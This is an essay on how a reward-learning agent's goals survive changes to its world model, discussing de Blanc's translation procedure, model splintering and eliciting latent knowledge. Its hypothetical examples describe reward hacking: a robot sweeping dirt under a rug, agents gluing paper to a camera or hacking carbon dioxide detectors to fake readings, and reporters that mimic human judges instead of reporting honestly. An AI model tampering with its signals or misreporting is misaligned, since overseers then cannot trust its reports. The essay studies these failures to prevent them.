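An agent that can tell two states apart might still merge them to save memory or time, especially if they look alike. As an illustration, suppose that a cleaning robot's old model distinguishes a clean floor, with a reward of 1, from a floor whose dirt is under the rug, with a reward of 0. Its new and smaller model has one state for both, "tidy floor". In the past, 80% of tidy floors were clean and 20% had dirt under the rug, so the robot gives the merged state the average:

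$$0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0=0.8$$

This correctly summarizes the past, but the 80% came from the robot's own habits. In the new model, mopping the dirt and sweeping it under the rug both lead to a state worth 0.8. Sweeping is quicker, so the robot starts to sweep. If 95% of its tidy floors soon have dirt under the rug, a tidy floor is worth 0.05 on average, but the robot still values it at 0.8 and would choose it over a different job with a certain reward of 0.5. The new hypothesis also fails the first test for anchoring, because a clean floor used to rank above dirt under the rug and now ties with it.

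The robot could keep re-estimating the average from its rewards. The average would then fall to 0.05, but the robot would learn only that tidy floors yield less reward than before, since its model has no state that records why. Merging states does no harm if they had equal rewards, and averaging their rewards does little harm if the agent can't change the proportions of the merged states.

### Replacement: the diamond maximizer

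Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, examines replacement through a hypothetical diamond maximizer. The exercise is to specify a program that, with as much computing power as it needs, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define precisely, as carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the exercise avoids the difficulty of stating complicated human values. But people may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and so what a carbon atom is. Even if they did, they might not be able to find the diamonds in the agent's model.

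The second difficulty is severe for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could be turning its actions into its observations and rewards. AIXI treats each program as a black box that outputs predictions. One of these programs may contain an atom-by-atom model of the world, but there is no general rule for counting the diamonds in it. AIXI can therefore maximise only functions of its inputs. For example, if its designers ask for pictures of diamonds, it will arrange for its webcam to receive those pictures.

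Arbital then restricts the agent to hypotheses in which the universe is a system of classical atoms, as in the physics of about 1900. Every carbon atom is now a basic object of type 6, with a list of the atoms it bonds to, and the program can find diamonds in the model by counting type-6 objects that have four type-6 neighbours. This method fails in the real universe, where atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics.

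Common sense suggests that an agent that learned nuclear physics would decide that a carbon atom is an atom with six protons in its nucleus, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls finding a rule for this the utility rebinding problem, and reported no known candidate formula. The restricted agent can't make this change because it can't represent nuclear physics. Its simplest explanation of quantum experiments is that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do to achieve this.

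An agent with a rule for rebinding would still face edge cases. Arbital's example is carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as other carbon but has two more neutrons than carbon-12. The article compares this with people's doubts about chimpanzees, which have many of the parts of a human mind but no recursive language. Neuroscience can list the parts, but it cannot settle how much to care about a creature that has only some of them. Arbital suggests separating edge cases from the formal problem, such as how to rebind the goal to at least carbon-12. The agent might refer the edge cases to its programmers. But "programmer" is also a term in the agent's ontology, so the agent may lose track of what that word refers to when its world model changes.

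Working systems would probably run into the problem well before they discovered new physics. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. According to Arbital, it would probably find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it learned anything new about what they are made of. If so, the typical change refines or merges everyday concepts, and the quantum example is an extreme case.

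### Whether an agent can abandon its ontology

The example of the agent restricted to classical atoms also suggests an objection to classifying these changes at all. The agent's beliefs and utility function share one ontology, which it can never abandon because it has no hypotheses outside it. New evidence will either confuse the agent or lead it to contrived explanations in the old terms, like the enormous computer. In both cases the utility function applies exactly as before, so on this view there is no ontological crisis, although the agent's goal never fitted the world.

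This is right about agents of that design. Their goal stays the same, but only in the sense that it still concerns fundamental carbon atoms, and no carbon atoms are fundamental. The designers wanted the agent to care about the material in jewellery, and a fixed ontology preserved the goal's wording but lost its connection to that material.

The objection doesn't apply to every agent whose starting beliefs cover a fixed set of hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses are always programs, but its most probable program can change from one that describes atoms to one that describes fields. A reward hypothesis that referred to such entities could therefore be subject to any of the five changes.

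Agents that learn both their world model and what their goal refers to seem to avoid the objection more fully. A commenter on the Arbital article argues that the process that taught an agent what a "programmer" is could teach it again under a new physical theory. More likely, the agent would adjust its beliefs about programmers and physics together, and what it knows about programmers would help shape what it believes about physics. An agent that has met many programmers has good reason to reject a theory in which programmers don't exist. The commenter adds that the difficulty may come from the diamond example, which makes it tempting to write the goal directly into a hard-coded model of the world, and reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently gave the same response.

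The reply makes total replacement look less likely, because a learned concept backed by a lot of evidence will usually have some counterpart in the new model. It gives less reason to think that the counterpart is the right one. Someone relearning the word "programmer" has many kinds of evidence about programmers, but a reward learner relearning "what reward equals" has only its past rewards, which fit several hypotheses, and its future rewards, which all come through the reward channel. It will find some referent for its hypothesis under the new physics, but that referent may be closer to the reward signal than the old one was.

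### Enlargement: the theory of growing awareness

Decision theorists have studied enlargement and refinement as "awareness growth", which happens when someone starts to consider possibilities that had not occurred to them. Ordinary Bayesian updating does not cover this because it only moves probability among possibilities already being considered.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build states from the acts a person could take and the consequences those acts could have. Each state specifies one consequence for every act, so two acts and two consequences give $2^2=4$ states. Discovering a new consequence enlarges the state space. With a third consequence, there are $3^2=9$ states, including the original four. If the person discovers a new act instead, the state space is refined, because each old state splits according to the new act's possible consequences. A third act would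 split each of the original four states in two, giving $2^3=8$.

Their theory links the person's beliefs before and after the discovery. Write $\pi$ for the old probabilities and $\pi^{*}$ for the new ones. After an enlargement, any two old states $s$ and $s'$ that the person thought possible must keep their relative probability:

$$\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(s')}=\frac{\pi^{*}(s)}{\pi^{*}(s')}$$

After a refinement, the same holds with each old state replaced by the set of new states it split into. Suppose an agent is 75% confident that the box will display a high number and 25% confident that it will display a low one. It then learns that the display can go blank. If it gives a blank display a probability of 20%, the other two probabilities must become 60% and 20%, which keeps their ratio at three to one. The theory does not determine the probability of a blank display. Karni and Vierø reply that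 ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's starting probabilities either.

For preferences, the main requirement is that the person keeps ranking gambles over the old consequences the same way. The new utility function then extends the old one and can give any value to the new consequences. This requirement, including the part about gambles, is close to the first test for anchoring. However, Karni and Vierø assume it as an axiom, so their theory describes an agent whose old preferences survive but does not explain what would make them survive.

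The axiom also covers only consequences that appear in both the old list and the new one. Discovering a new act splits states but not consequences. If the consequence "a diamond" splits into carbon-12 diamond and carbon-13 diamond, the old consequence is no longer on the list, and the axiom places no constraint on the two new ones. This is what happens when a term in a reward hypothesis splits. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the theory to discoveries that rule out some states the person used to think possible, which brings it closer to replacement, but the old consequences must still be recognisable afterwards.

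Even the rule about beliefs has exceptions. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who is going to see a film in French or German and wonders whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. They then realize that the language might be easy or hard. They expect easy language because they know the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and they associate easy language with thrillers. They reasonably become more confident that the film is a thriller, although the change was a pure refinement. Steele and Stefánsson also give an example of enlargement, in which nineteenth-century physicists hear of special relativity and revise their relative confidence in old claims about the speed of light.

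*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) concludes that there is no general notion of conservative change when awareness grows, because the boundary between old and new commitments blurs. This matters for a reward hypothesis because it is a belief about what reward equals. An agent that learns about cameras may have good reason to rethink that belief. A changed ranking therefore does not show that the agent reasoned badly, though it may still show that the hypothesis is no longer anchored.

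Philosophers also disagree about whether enlargement is a separate kind of change. Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that every growth in awareness is a refinement. Someone who has never heard of short stories might wonder whether a wrapped book is a novel or a volume of poems. On de Canson's account, this person already has a catch-all possibility that the book is something else, and learning about short stories splits it. Steele and Stefánsson object that a person can't form an idea of all the other ways the world might be.

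The catch-all would fill the gap in a reward hypothesis's table, but the difficulty would remain because the agent would have chosen the catch-all's reward before knowing which outcomes it covered. If the old hypothesis gave a reward of 0 to "anything else", a blank display would get 0, and so would every other surprise, good or bad.

### One number becomes two

The most important split for anchoring is between the target and the signal. Suppose the agent's model starts with one variable $V$, "the number", and the agent hypothesizes that reward equals $V$. It has not yet considered that a camera could be wrong. Its new model has two variables, $B$ for the number on the box and $C$ for the number the camera records. In every case the agent has encountered, $B=C=V$.

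The old hypothesis now has many possible successors. Reward could equal $B$, or $C$, or their average, or the lower of the two. Any function $g(B,C)$ fits the old cases as long as $g(v,v)=v$ for every number $v$. Reverse Bayesianism would at most preserve the agent's overall confidence in this family of hypotheses, without determining how to divide that confidence between $B$ and $C$.

Anna Mahtani's objection to reverse Bayesianism in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* has much the same structure. You are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give each of them a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. Since you know of no other tenant, "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" are equivalent for you. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If the probabilities of the two statements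 must keep their one-to-one ratio, the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero, and you could never take the new possibility seriously.

In the singer case, a natural response is to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely, at 0.4 each for example, and give the other tenant 0.2, so that the probability of "a tenant" rises. But Mahtani has a second case with the same structure in which this response is wrong. You are about to see the toss of a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Here the ratio between heads and tails must stay the same, so heads stays at 0.5 and the probability of "a lion" falls, perhaps to 0.4, with 0.1 going to Stonehenge. No rule based only on the form of the old beliefs and the new possibilities can give both answers.

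Her cases also show that the classification depends on how one describes the old model. Discovering the other tenant splits the old possibility "a tenant" but adds to the list "the landlord or Bob". The same is true of $V$. If $V$ was "the number", the agent has refined its ontology. If $V$ was the number on the box, the agent has kept that variable and discovered a new one, the camera's reading. If $V$ was the camera's reading, it has instead discovered the number on the box. So the agent cannot use the classification to find out what $V$ was, because it must already assume an answer to classify the change.

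"Reward equals $V$" may never have been a distal hypothesis. The old model could not represent the difference between the world and the signal, so calling the hypothesis distal may just read the new distinction back into the old model. But the old model may have made other predictions about $V$ that fit only one of the new variables. If it predicted that the number keeps tracking the state of the world at night, when the camera is off, then $V$ behaved like $B$ and the hypothesis was distal in effect, because the number on the box does this and the camera's reading does not. If it instead predicted that the number disappears whenever someone switches off the lights, $V$ behaved like $C$. If it predicted neither, or both, its predictions do not determine whether the hypothesis was distal.

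Mahtani argues that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered, and these attitudes show up as dispositions. Discovering another tenant will hardly surprise you if this is your first visit to what looks like shared housing, but it will astonish you if Bob and the landlord are close friends whose small flat you know well. The possibility had not occurred to you in either case, so the difference must come from something already in your state of mind.

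For an artificial agent, this suggests an experiment. An experimenter could copy the agent at the moment of the split, give the copy the new model but no further rewards, and offer it a choice between a plan that raises only $B$ and one that raises only $C$. The copy's choice would reveal a disposition that the agent had before it could collect any evidence from the reward channel. The test has to happen this early because, after a few experiments with sheets of paper, the agent would favour $C$ whatever $V$ used to be about.

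The experiment may not settle much, because the program has to extend its old reward to the new variables before it can choose, and its choice may depend on an arbitrary detail of how it does so, such as which variable was assigned the old memory address. Mahtani does not claim that her account covers radically new concepts or the learning of young children, and an agent that has just discovered that cameras can be wrong may be more like a young child than like a guest who had overlooked a tenant.

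## Translating the old reward into the new world model

So far we have taken the translation map as given. But an agent that splits "the number" $V$ into the number on the box, $B$, and the number the camera records, $C$, still has to match each new state to an old one. Where $B$ and $C$ differ, the match determines whether the reward hypothesis is about the box or the camera.

### Computing the map from the two models

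De Blanc proposed a procedure that uses the structure of the old and new models to compute the map. Each model has a finite list of hidden states. At every time step, the agent acts, the action and the previous state determine the probabilities of the new state, and the new state determines the probabilities of what the agent observes. The two models need to share only their lists of possible actions and observations, which belong to the agent's body and stay the same when its theories change.

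De Blanc wanted the map to depend only on how the states behave, not on their names. If the two models have exactly the same structure, the map should match their states one to one, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should come close to doing so. His reason was that both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

As before, $O_1$ is the old ontology and $O_2$ is the new one. The table $T_1^x$ gives the old model's probabilities of moving between states under action $x$, and $A_1$ gives its observation probabilities. $T_2^x$ and $A_2$ do the same for the new model. The procedure searches for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones and a map $\psi$ from old states to new ones. Both maps can be probabilistic, so $\phi$ can send a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3.

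A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model with $\phi$, apply the old model's table and translate the result back with $\psi$. The prediction should come out close to the new model's own. The procedure measures the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$ is

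$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is zero if the two are equal and infinite if $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. The procedure picks the $\phi$ and $\psi$ that minimise the total

$$\sum_{x} D\big(T_2^x\,\|\,\psi T_1^x\phi\big)+D\big(A_2\,\|\,A_1\phi\big)+\sum_{x} D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi T_2^x\psi\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_2\psi\big)$$

where $D$ of two tables adds up the divergences of their columns. (The observation terms here follow the paper's text. The paper's displayed formula has an extra factor in them, apparently a misprint, since the tables' sizes would not fit together.)

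The new reward of a state is then the average of the old rewards, weighted by $\phi$:

$$R_2(s)=\sum_{r\in O_1}\phi(r\mid s)\,R_1(r)$$

De Blanc's paper is about utility functions that programmers write for an ontology they understand. He suggests that, before anyone turns the agent on, the program could translate such a function into every ontology the agent might adopt. The agent would start with a complete utility function.

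### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tested the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

A simple search that improves the maps in small steps found several different solutions, depending on where it started. The best of ten runs gave this $\phi$:

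| New cell | Old cell | Reward for the right end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

So the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the end cells, but the new middle cell is recovered only 28% of the time.

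The example is easy because the agent can see the right end. Suppose its goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, two steps from the left wall and one from the right. The same $\phi$ gives a reward of 1 to the fourth new cell and about 0.5 to the third. The translation preserves the distance from the right wall and mostly loses the distance from the left, though the old goal favoured neither.

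In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought that choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems that a search for specific algorithms is doomed or at least very premature. Another liked the idea of making the models simulate each other but found much of the method unmotivated. This commenter asked why de Blanc used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if $p$ and $q$ are swapped, and whether an agent that used it would behave erratically over a series of ontology changes.

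De Blanc largely concedes the first point. He says his method is ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies, and he hopes mainly to get others to work on the problem. The asymmetry has some justification, because each model's table counts as the truth when the other model is imitating it, and the total includes both directions. But in each direction, the total has one transition term for every action and only one observation term. It would therefore give matching observations much less relative weight for an agent with a hundred possible actions than for an agent with two, for no good reason.

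The agent may not need to compute the map from scratch, since the evidence for a new theory often shows how the old quantities relate to the new ones. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities. But even a map that comes with the new theory can give a poor reward. Suppose an agent gets more reward the further it is along a line of ten positions, then learns that there are really a hundred. If each block of ten new positions maps to one old position, moving from 31 to 38 gains nothing and moving from 39 to 40 gains a whole point. A smooth increase seems more sensible. An uncertain $\phi$ can produce one, but the procedure chooses $\phi$ without using the old reward, so it does not favor maps that make the new reward smooth.

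### Where to send B = 0, C = 1

For simplicity, let each number be either 0 or 1. The new model then has four states. Two are easy to translate, because $B=C=0$ must map to $V=0$ and $B=C=1$ to $V=1$. But if the box displays 0 while the camera records 1, because someone is holding up a sheet of paper, the state could map to either value of $V$.

Suppose the camera image is all the agent observes, and that its old model expected the image to match $V$ 95% of the time. In the new model, the state $B=0,C=1$ always produces an image of a 1. The old state $V=1$ gives that image a probability of 0.95, so the mismatch is $-\ln 0.95\approx 0.05$. The old state $V=0$ gives it a probability of 0.05, and the mismatch is $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.0$. Matching the observations therefore sends the state to $V=1$. By the same reasoning, $B=1,C=0$ goes to $V=0$:

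| $B$ | $C$ | Old state | Translated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $V=0$ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | $V=1$ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | $V=0$ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | $V=1$ | 1 |

The last column is the same as the column for $C$. The agent now has a proximal hypothesis, although it has run no experiments and received no surprising reward. The agent may have called its old variable "the number on the box", but this does not affect the result because the procedure does not use variable names.

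A second instrument could change the result, as it did in the test based on Dretske's argument. Suppose the agent also has the data cable to the box's memory, and in its old model the cable is right 99% of the time, with errors independent of the camera's. In the disputed state, the camera reads 1 and the cable reads 0. The old model gives this pair a probability of $0.05\times 0.99\approx 0.05$ if $V=0$ and $0.95\times 0.01\approx 0.01$ if $V=1$, so the translation assigns the state to $V=0$ and the translated reward equals $B$. If the camera were more reliable than the cable in the old model, the translation would assign the state to $V=1$.

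Later observations can also help. Suppose there is only the camera again, but the paper soon falls down and the camera goes back to showing a 0. If the old model gives the number a 99% chance of staying the same from one moment to the next, then a sudden fall from $V=1$ to $V=0$ has a probability of 0.01 and adds a mismatch of about 4.6 for each action. This is more than the 3.0 added by treating the image as a misreading, so the procedure assigns the state to $V=0$. In effect, it chooses between a misreading and a real change by which is more probable under the old model.

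This works only if the paper falls down. If someone glues it to the lens, the camera keeps seeing a 1, and the old model can predict everything that follows by assuming $V=1$. The transitions no longer favour $V=0$, so the observations determine the mapping, and the state maps to $V=1$. Permanent tampering is thus more likely than temporary tampering to count as a high number. This is a serious fault because an agent that wanted to keep a false reading would make the tampering permanent.

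The result also depends on whether the reward is one of the observations that the procedure tries to match. Once the agent knows the wiring, its new model predicts a reward of 1 whenever $C=1$. Under its old hypothesis, reward equals $V$, so the reward could be 1 only if $V=1$. If the reward is included, sending $B=0,C=1$ to $V=0$ therefore has an infinite mismatch, however many cables the agent has. An agent that wants to know what its old hypothesis was about should leave its reward out of the comparison.

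Besides better instruments and longer predictions, the agent could use a direct instruction that a false reading of 1 counts as 0. The models do not contain that information, so someone has to supply it, and the agent has to know when to ask for it.

### Checking whether there is one natural translation

De Blanc's procedure always returns a map, so it has the weakness that Demski sees in general matching rules. The 2020 idea of model splintering is to check first whether the reward still has a single natural meaning in the new ontology.

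In this approach, a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments where the model is supposed to apply, and probabilities that predict some features from others. The features of the ideal gas law, for example, are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, and the law applies under ordinary conditions. A more accurate law adds a feature for the space the molecules take up, which differs between gases. "A litre of gas" then splits into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on.

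Let $q$ be the map that takes a new environment to the old one it corresponds to, for those new environments that have an old counterpart. A rewriting of the old reward $R$ is any reward $R^{*}$ on the new features with

$$R^{*}(e)=R(q(e))\quad\text{wherever } q(e) \text{ exists}$$

This is a slightly stronger form of the first test for anchoring, because it requires equal rewards and not just the same ranking. Everywhere else, $R^{*}$ can take any value.

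Suppose a sorting robot works in a warehouse where every object is either a smooth red cube that stays dark at night or a furry blue egg that glows. Its old model contains only colours, and it gets 1 point for each red object. Its new model adds texture, shape and glow. Many rewards in the new features agree on everything in the warehouse, but they disagree about a furry red cube that stays dark:

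| New reward | Smooth red cube | Furry red cube |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for red | 1 | 1 |
| 1 for smooth | 1 | 0 |
| A quarter each for red, smooth, cube and dark | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 for cube, half each for smooth and dark, minus 1 for red | 1 | 0.5 |

The bottom row lowers an object's score for being red, but this does no harm while the features go together. If the robot can see only that something is red, it infers that the thing is also a smooth, dark cube and correctly gives it 1 point. When the furry red cube arrives, the robot's reward splinters, because several natural ways to rewrite it disagree by more than a small amount. Adding features does not always cause this. If every cube turned out to be either red or reddish-purple, and every egg some shade of blue, the natural rewritings would still agree on every object.

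The restriction to natural rewritings is essential because "1 for red, except for that cube over there" also fits the past, and if it counted, every reward would splinter with every new object. Natural rewritings are supposed to be simple in terms of the new features, but the theory does not define a measure of simplicity or a threshold for too much disagreement. Simplicity also depends on which features the agent has, so an agent with a clumsy representation of the box might not count $B$ as a natural candidate.

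The result can also depend on the intermediate steps. Suppose the robot first moves to a bigger warehouse where colour and shape vary independently, while its model still has only colours. The natural extension of its reward is to count red objects. If it then learns about shapes, it keeps counting red objects, apparently without any ambiguity. But if it compares its final model directly with the original warehouse, it finds that the reward could have been about colour or shape. The intermediate step removed the ambiguity only because the model didn't yet include shape. The agent should therefore check every new model against the original training situation instead of the latest translation of its reward. The same would apply to an agent whose model at some stage contained only the camera image and not the objects that produced it.

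For the box, $B$ and $C$ are both simple rewritings of $V$, and they disagree at $B=0,C=1$. The reward has splintered, so the agent should ask a person or act cautiously. One cautious rule is to judge each outcome by the lowest reward that any natural candidate gives it. If the box displays 0.4 and the agent holds up a sheet that reads 0.9, the lowest reward is still 0.4, so the agent gains nothing. An agent with this rule would have reason to keep the camera working, since a low reading would also lower its score, but it could not gain from a false high one. This seems to me much better than the result of de Blanc's procedure, and it requires only that $B$ be among the candidates.

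A reward can also fail in an unfamiliar situation when no features have changed. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs may sort animals by colour and then mistake a white cat for a dog, even though its features are still the same pixels. Asking a person may be the right response to both this kind of failure and splintering. But they have to be prevented differently, because this failure comes from a change in the surroundings, while splintering comes from the learner changing its own model.

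Later work on the same approach uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a feature from one world model to another, and "value extrapolation" if the feature is a reward or goal. One of its examples is an agent whose reward rises as atmospheric carbon dioxide falls, as measured by detectors spread over the Earth's surface. If the agent hacks the detectors, we could equally say that the concept of measured carbon dioxide has broken down, that the link between carbon dioxide and the reward has broken, or that the link between the reward and its signal has broken. All three descriptions fit because "carbon dioxide", as the agent learned it, referred to several things that had always gone together. The new terms help describe the task, but they don't provide a way to choose which of those things to keep.

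### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule for that choice. If $X$ turns out to consist of $Y$, then by default $Y$ takes on the value of $X$. In the article's example, people value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that heat doesn't exist and that nothing warm was ever worth having, or that heat is real and made of moving particles. The article recommends the second conclusion, under which they would still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter.

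This is a recommendation about what to value, and physics can't prove it. Arbital compares someone who is confused about heat with two agents who aren't. One has dropped warmth from its values, and the other values the motion of particles. Neither of these agents wants to become the other, so a wish for consistency isn't enough to choose between them. The article appeals instead to the intuitions of people who haven't decided yet.

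Even someone who accepts the rule may not know what $Y$ is. If people had used "warmth" for both fireplaces and chili peppers, they would find that the two have little in common physically. They could value both, or decide that they had never really cared about one of them. $V$ splits into $B$ and $C$ in a similar way, except that $B$ and $C$ are not parts of $V$. The rule applies when a thing turns out to have components, as a diamond does, but it helps less when one concept turns out to have covered both a cause and its effect.

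The agent also has to choose how far to go back from its theory of value toward the simpler preferences that led to it. Suppose people believed that heat was an invisible fluid, caloric, and developed a theory on which caloric was the valuable thing. When they learn that there is no caloric, it seems better to drop the theory, return to the simple liking for warmth that led to it, and attach that liking to the motion of particles. Looking for the nearest substitute for caloric, perhaps electricity, would be absurd. But the article doesn't recommend always going back. Someone who believes in private property and then learns that objects are made of atoms can keep their whole theory of property, because it never depended on a mistake about atoms. The article lists several possible policies and leaves open which theories to keep.

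When people go back, they return to feelings they had before the theory. An agent that learned its hypothesis from reward can only go back to its record of past observations and rewards, which fits $B$ and $C$ equally well. If it drops "reward equals $V$" and starts again from that record, it loses whatever the old model had built into $V$, such as the prediction that the number keeps its value while the camera is off. Going back could therefore remove the best evidence that the hypothesis was distal.

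Another guide, from Arbital, is to consider what someone would have valued if they had always known the truth. A child who grew up knowing about particles would presumably like warm particles. But this guide also leaves the disputed state unassigned, because an agent that had always known about cameras would still have had to choose between $B$ and $C$.

### Learning the translation from examples

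If the two models do not determine the translation, people might teach it with examples. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The predictor may represent the tampering internally, since this helps it predict the footage, but a person watching the footage cannot see the tampering.

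The proposed remedy is a reporter, a second program that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human terms. In a standard example, the question is whether a diamond is still in its vault. People label many situations simple enough for them to judge, and training adjusts the reporter until it gives the same answers. The reporter is then a learned translation from the predictor's ontology to the human one.

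Two different reporters would do perfectly in training. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and reports that. A human simulator works out what the footage will look like and gives the answer a person would give after watching it. The two agree in the labelled cases because the people judged those cases correctly. If a thief has taken the diamond and left a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

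The human simulator and the direct translator correspond to the two translations of $B=0,C=1$. The human simulator is like matching on observations, since it reports what the old model would have concluded from the camera. The direct translator requires knowing what the old model was meant to estimate. An agent that keeps a copy of its old model already has the equivalent of a human simulator, but the copy's conclusions are the wrong thing to reward if the images are false.

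More examples of the same kind would not help, because the two reporters agree on all of them. Examples with a fooled camera would help if the people who label them know about the trick. But a reporter that simulates better-informed people would fit those examples too, and the problem returns for any trick those people would miss.

Another approach is to change what training rewards. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a bonus for reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's state. The bonus is meant to favour a direct translator, whose answers depend on what is really going on, over a human simulator, which gives the same answer to every situation that looks the same. But a reporter can also earn the bonus by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. It works out which situations a person would consider possible given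 the footage, picks one at random and describes it. Its answers vary as much as the bonus requires but contain no information about the diamond beyond what the footage shows. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, so is this trick, and a preference for simple or fast reporters would not remove it.

### Whether a translator could extend itself to every case

There is a more general argument against learning a complete translation from a finite set of examples. Suppose an algorithm takes some correctly labeled easy cases and returns a reporter that is guaranteed never to answer "yes" wrongly and to correctly settle at least one case outside the easy set. We could add that case to the easy set, run the algorithm again, and repeat. If this continued without limit, the reporter would eventually settle every case, including those so strange that people would have to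 revise their concepts to judge them.

How people revise their concepts depends partly on what they care about. Suppose a surgical robot replaces a dog's body with its exact mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog's molecules now have the opposite handedness to those in all food on Earth, so it starves. Someone who had never heard of molecular handedness would not have labelled any examples that distinguish this from turning the dog around. If the robot did the same to a diamond, nobody would mind. To know that the transformation is harmless for diamonds and fatal for dogs, a translator must know what matters about each. The training labels covered only plain factual questions about familiar situations. If the reporter still got the strange cases right, it is hard to see where it got the information about values, which suggests that no algorithm can offer both guarantees.

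One reply is that the algorithm can make progress forever without reaching every case. Suppose the easy set contains only short texts, and the algorithm learns that blank spaces at the end of a text make no difference. In each round, it can settle texts with one more blank space at the end, without ever settling a long text made of words. The argument therefore needs a stronger guarantee, for example that each round settles some fixed share of the remaining cases.

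Another reply is that repetition cannot create information, so the first set of labels and the algorithm's assumptions must already imply any information in the final reporter. Defenders of the argument agree, and say this is why the guarantees look too strong. They add that the rounds might just be steps in one long calculation, so the question is how much the first labels imply.

The guarantee of never being wrong is also unrealistic. If each round had an independent 1% chance of introducing a mistake, the chance of a hundred rounds without a mistake would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Training several reporters and accepting only the answers they all give would lower the error rate if their mistakes were independent, but reporters trained on the same labels may all be wrong about the same cases.

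For a reward hypothesis, the most important reply is that a translator does not have to answer every question. It could answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", and the planner could look for plans that end in a clear "yes". To keep the diamond safe, for example, the planner can leave it in the vault, and then nobody has to decide whether a diamond that has been taken apart and reassembled is the same one. Likewise, an agent with a camera and a box can often choose plans that keep $B$ and $C$ equal, and every reasonable translation assigns such a plan the same reward.

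Nobody has turned the argument into a formal proof, and I think it works only against a translator that is meant to settle every case. A partial translator would be enough for many purposes, but it must detect ambiguous cases. It could miss the mirrored dog, because if nobody involved knows about molecular handedness, the translator may have no basis for flagging the case as ambiguous.

### What feedback on answers can guarantee

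*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) gives a formal result about a more limited goal, getting a system to report what it believes. It describes the training set-up with a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects that also includes the agent's decisions and the score it is trained to maximise. In this set-up, the developers' feedback cannot depend directly on variables they can't observe.

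In one example, an agent answers questions about the weather using a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which the developers also have. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the agent may be able to infer whether the sun was shining, but sunshine doesn't directly affect the agent's score. An honest agent reports its best guess about the sunshine, but another agent could give the answer that the developers would judge to be true.

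Changes in the measurements can separate the two. Suppose the agent knows that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If the developers check its answers against a second weather station, the agent does best by working out the wind from its other measurements. If they have only the jammed gauge, an agent that predicts their evaluation would answer "no wind" even when it believes there is a gale.

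Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. A strategy that doesn't distinguish among agents that perform optimally under every change in the environment may select one that simulates the evaluation. They also show that correct feedback can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly under certain conditions. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that usually work, or strategies that examine how the agent arrives at its answers.

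This makes the human simulator harder to dismiss as a problem of careless labelling. It also suggests that designers should not expect to confirm a translated reward hypothesis just by checking the agent's answers in cases they can judge. An agent that translates its own reward can inspect both models, but it may still arrive at the camera's number if it only matches predicted observations.

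## Defining rewards that need no translation

De Blanc's procedure and a learned reporter both start with one ontology and look for its equivalent in another. Designers could avoid this translation by defining the reward in terms of the agent's actions and observations, which every ontology shares. A reward that depends only on past observations does this, but it gives a faked reading the same score as a real one. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) instead bases the reward on what the agent could observe in the future.

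### A reward that no observation can reveal

Kosoy studies agents that care about things they do not see. Someone in Dominica who donates to a malaria charity may never learn whether the money saved anyone. Her first example shows what can go wrong with the seemingly natural way to model such an agent, which is to make reward a function of the hidden state of the world.

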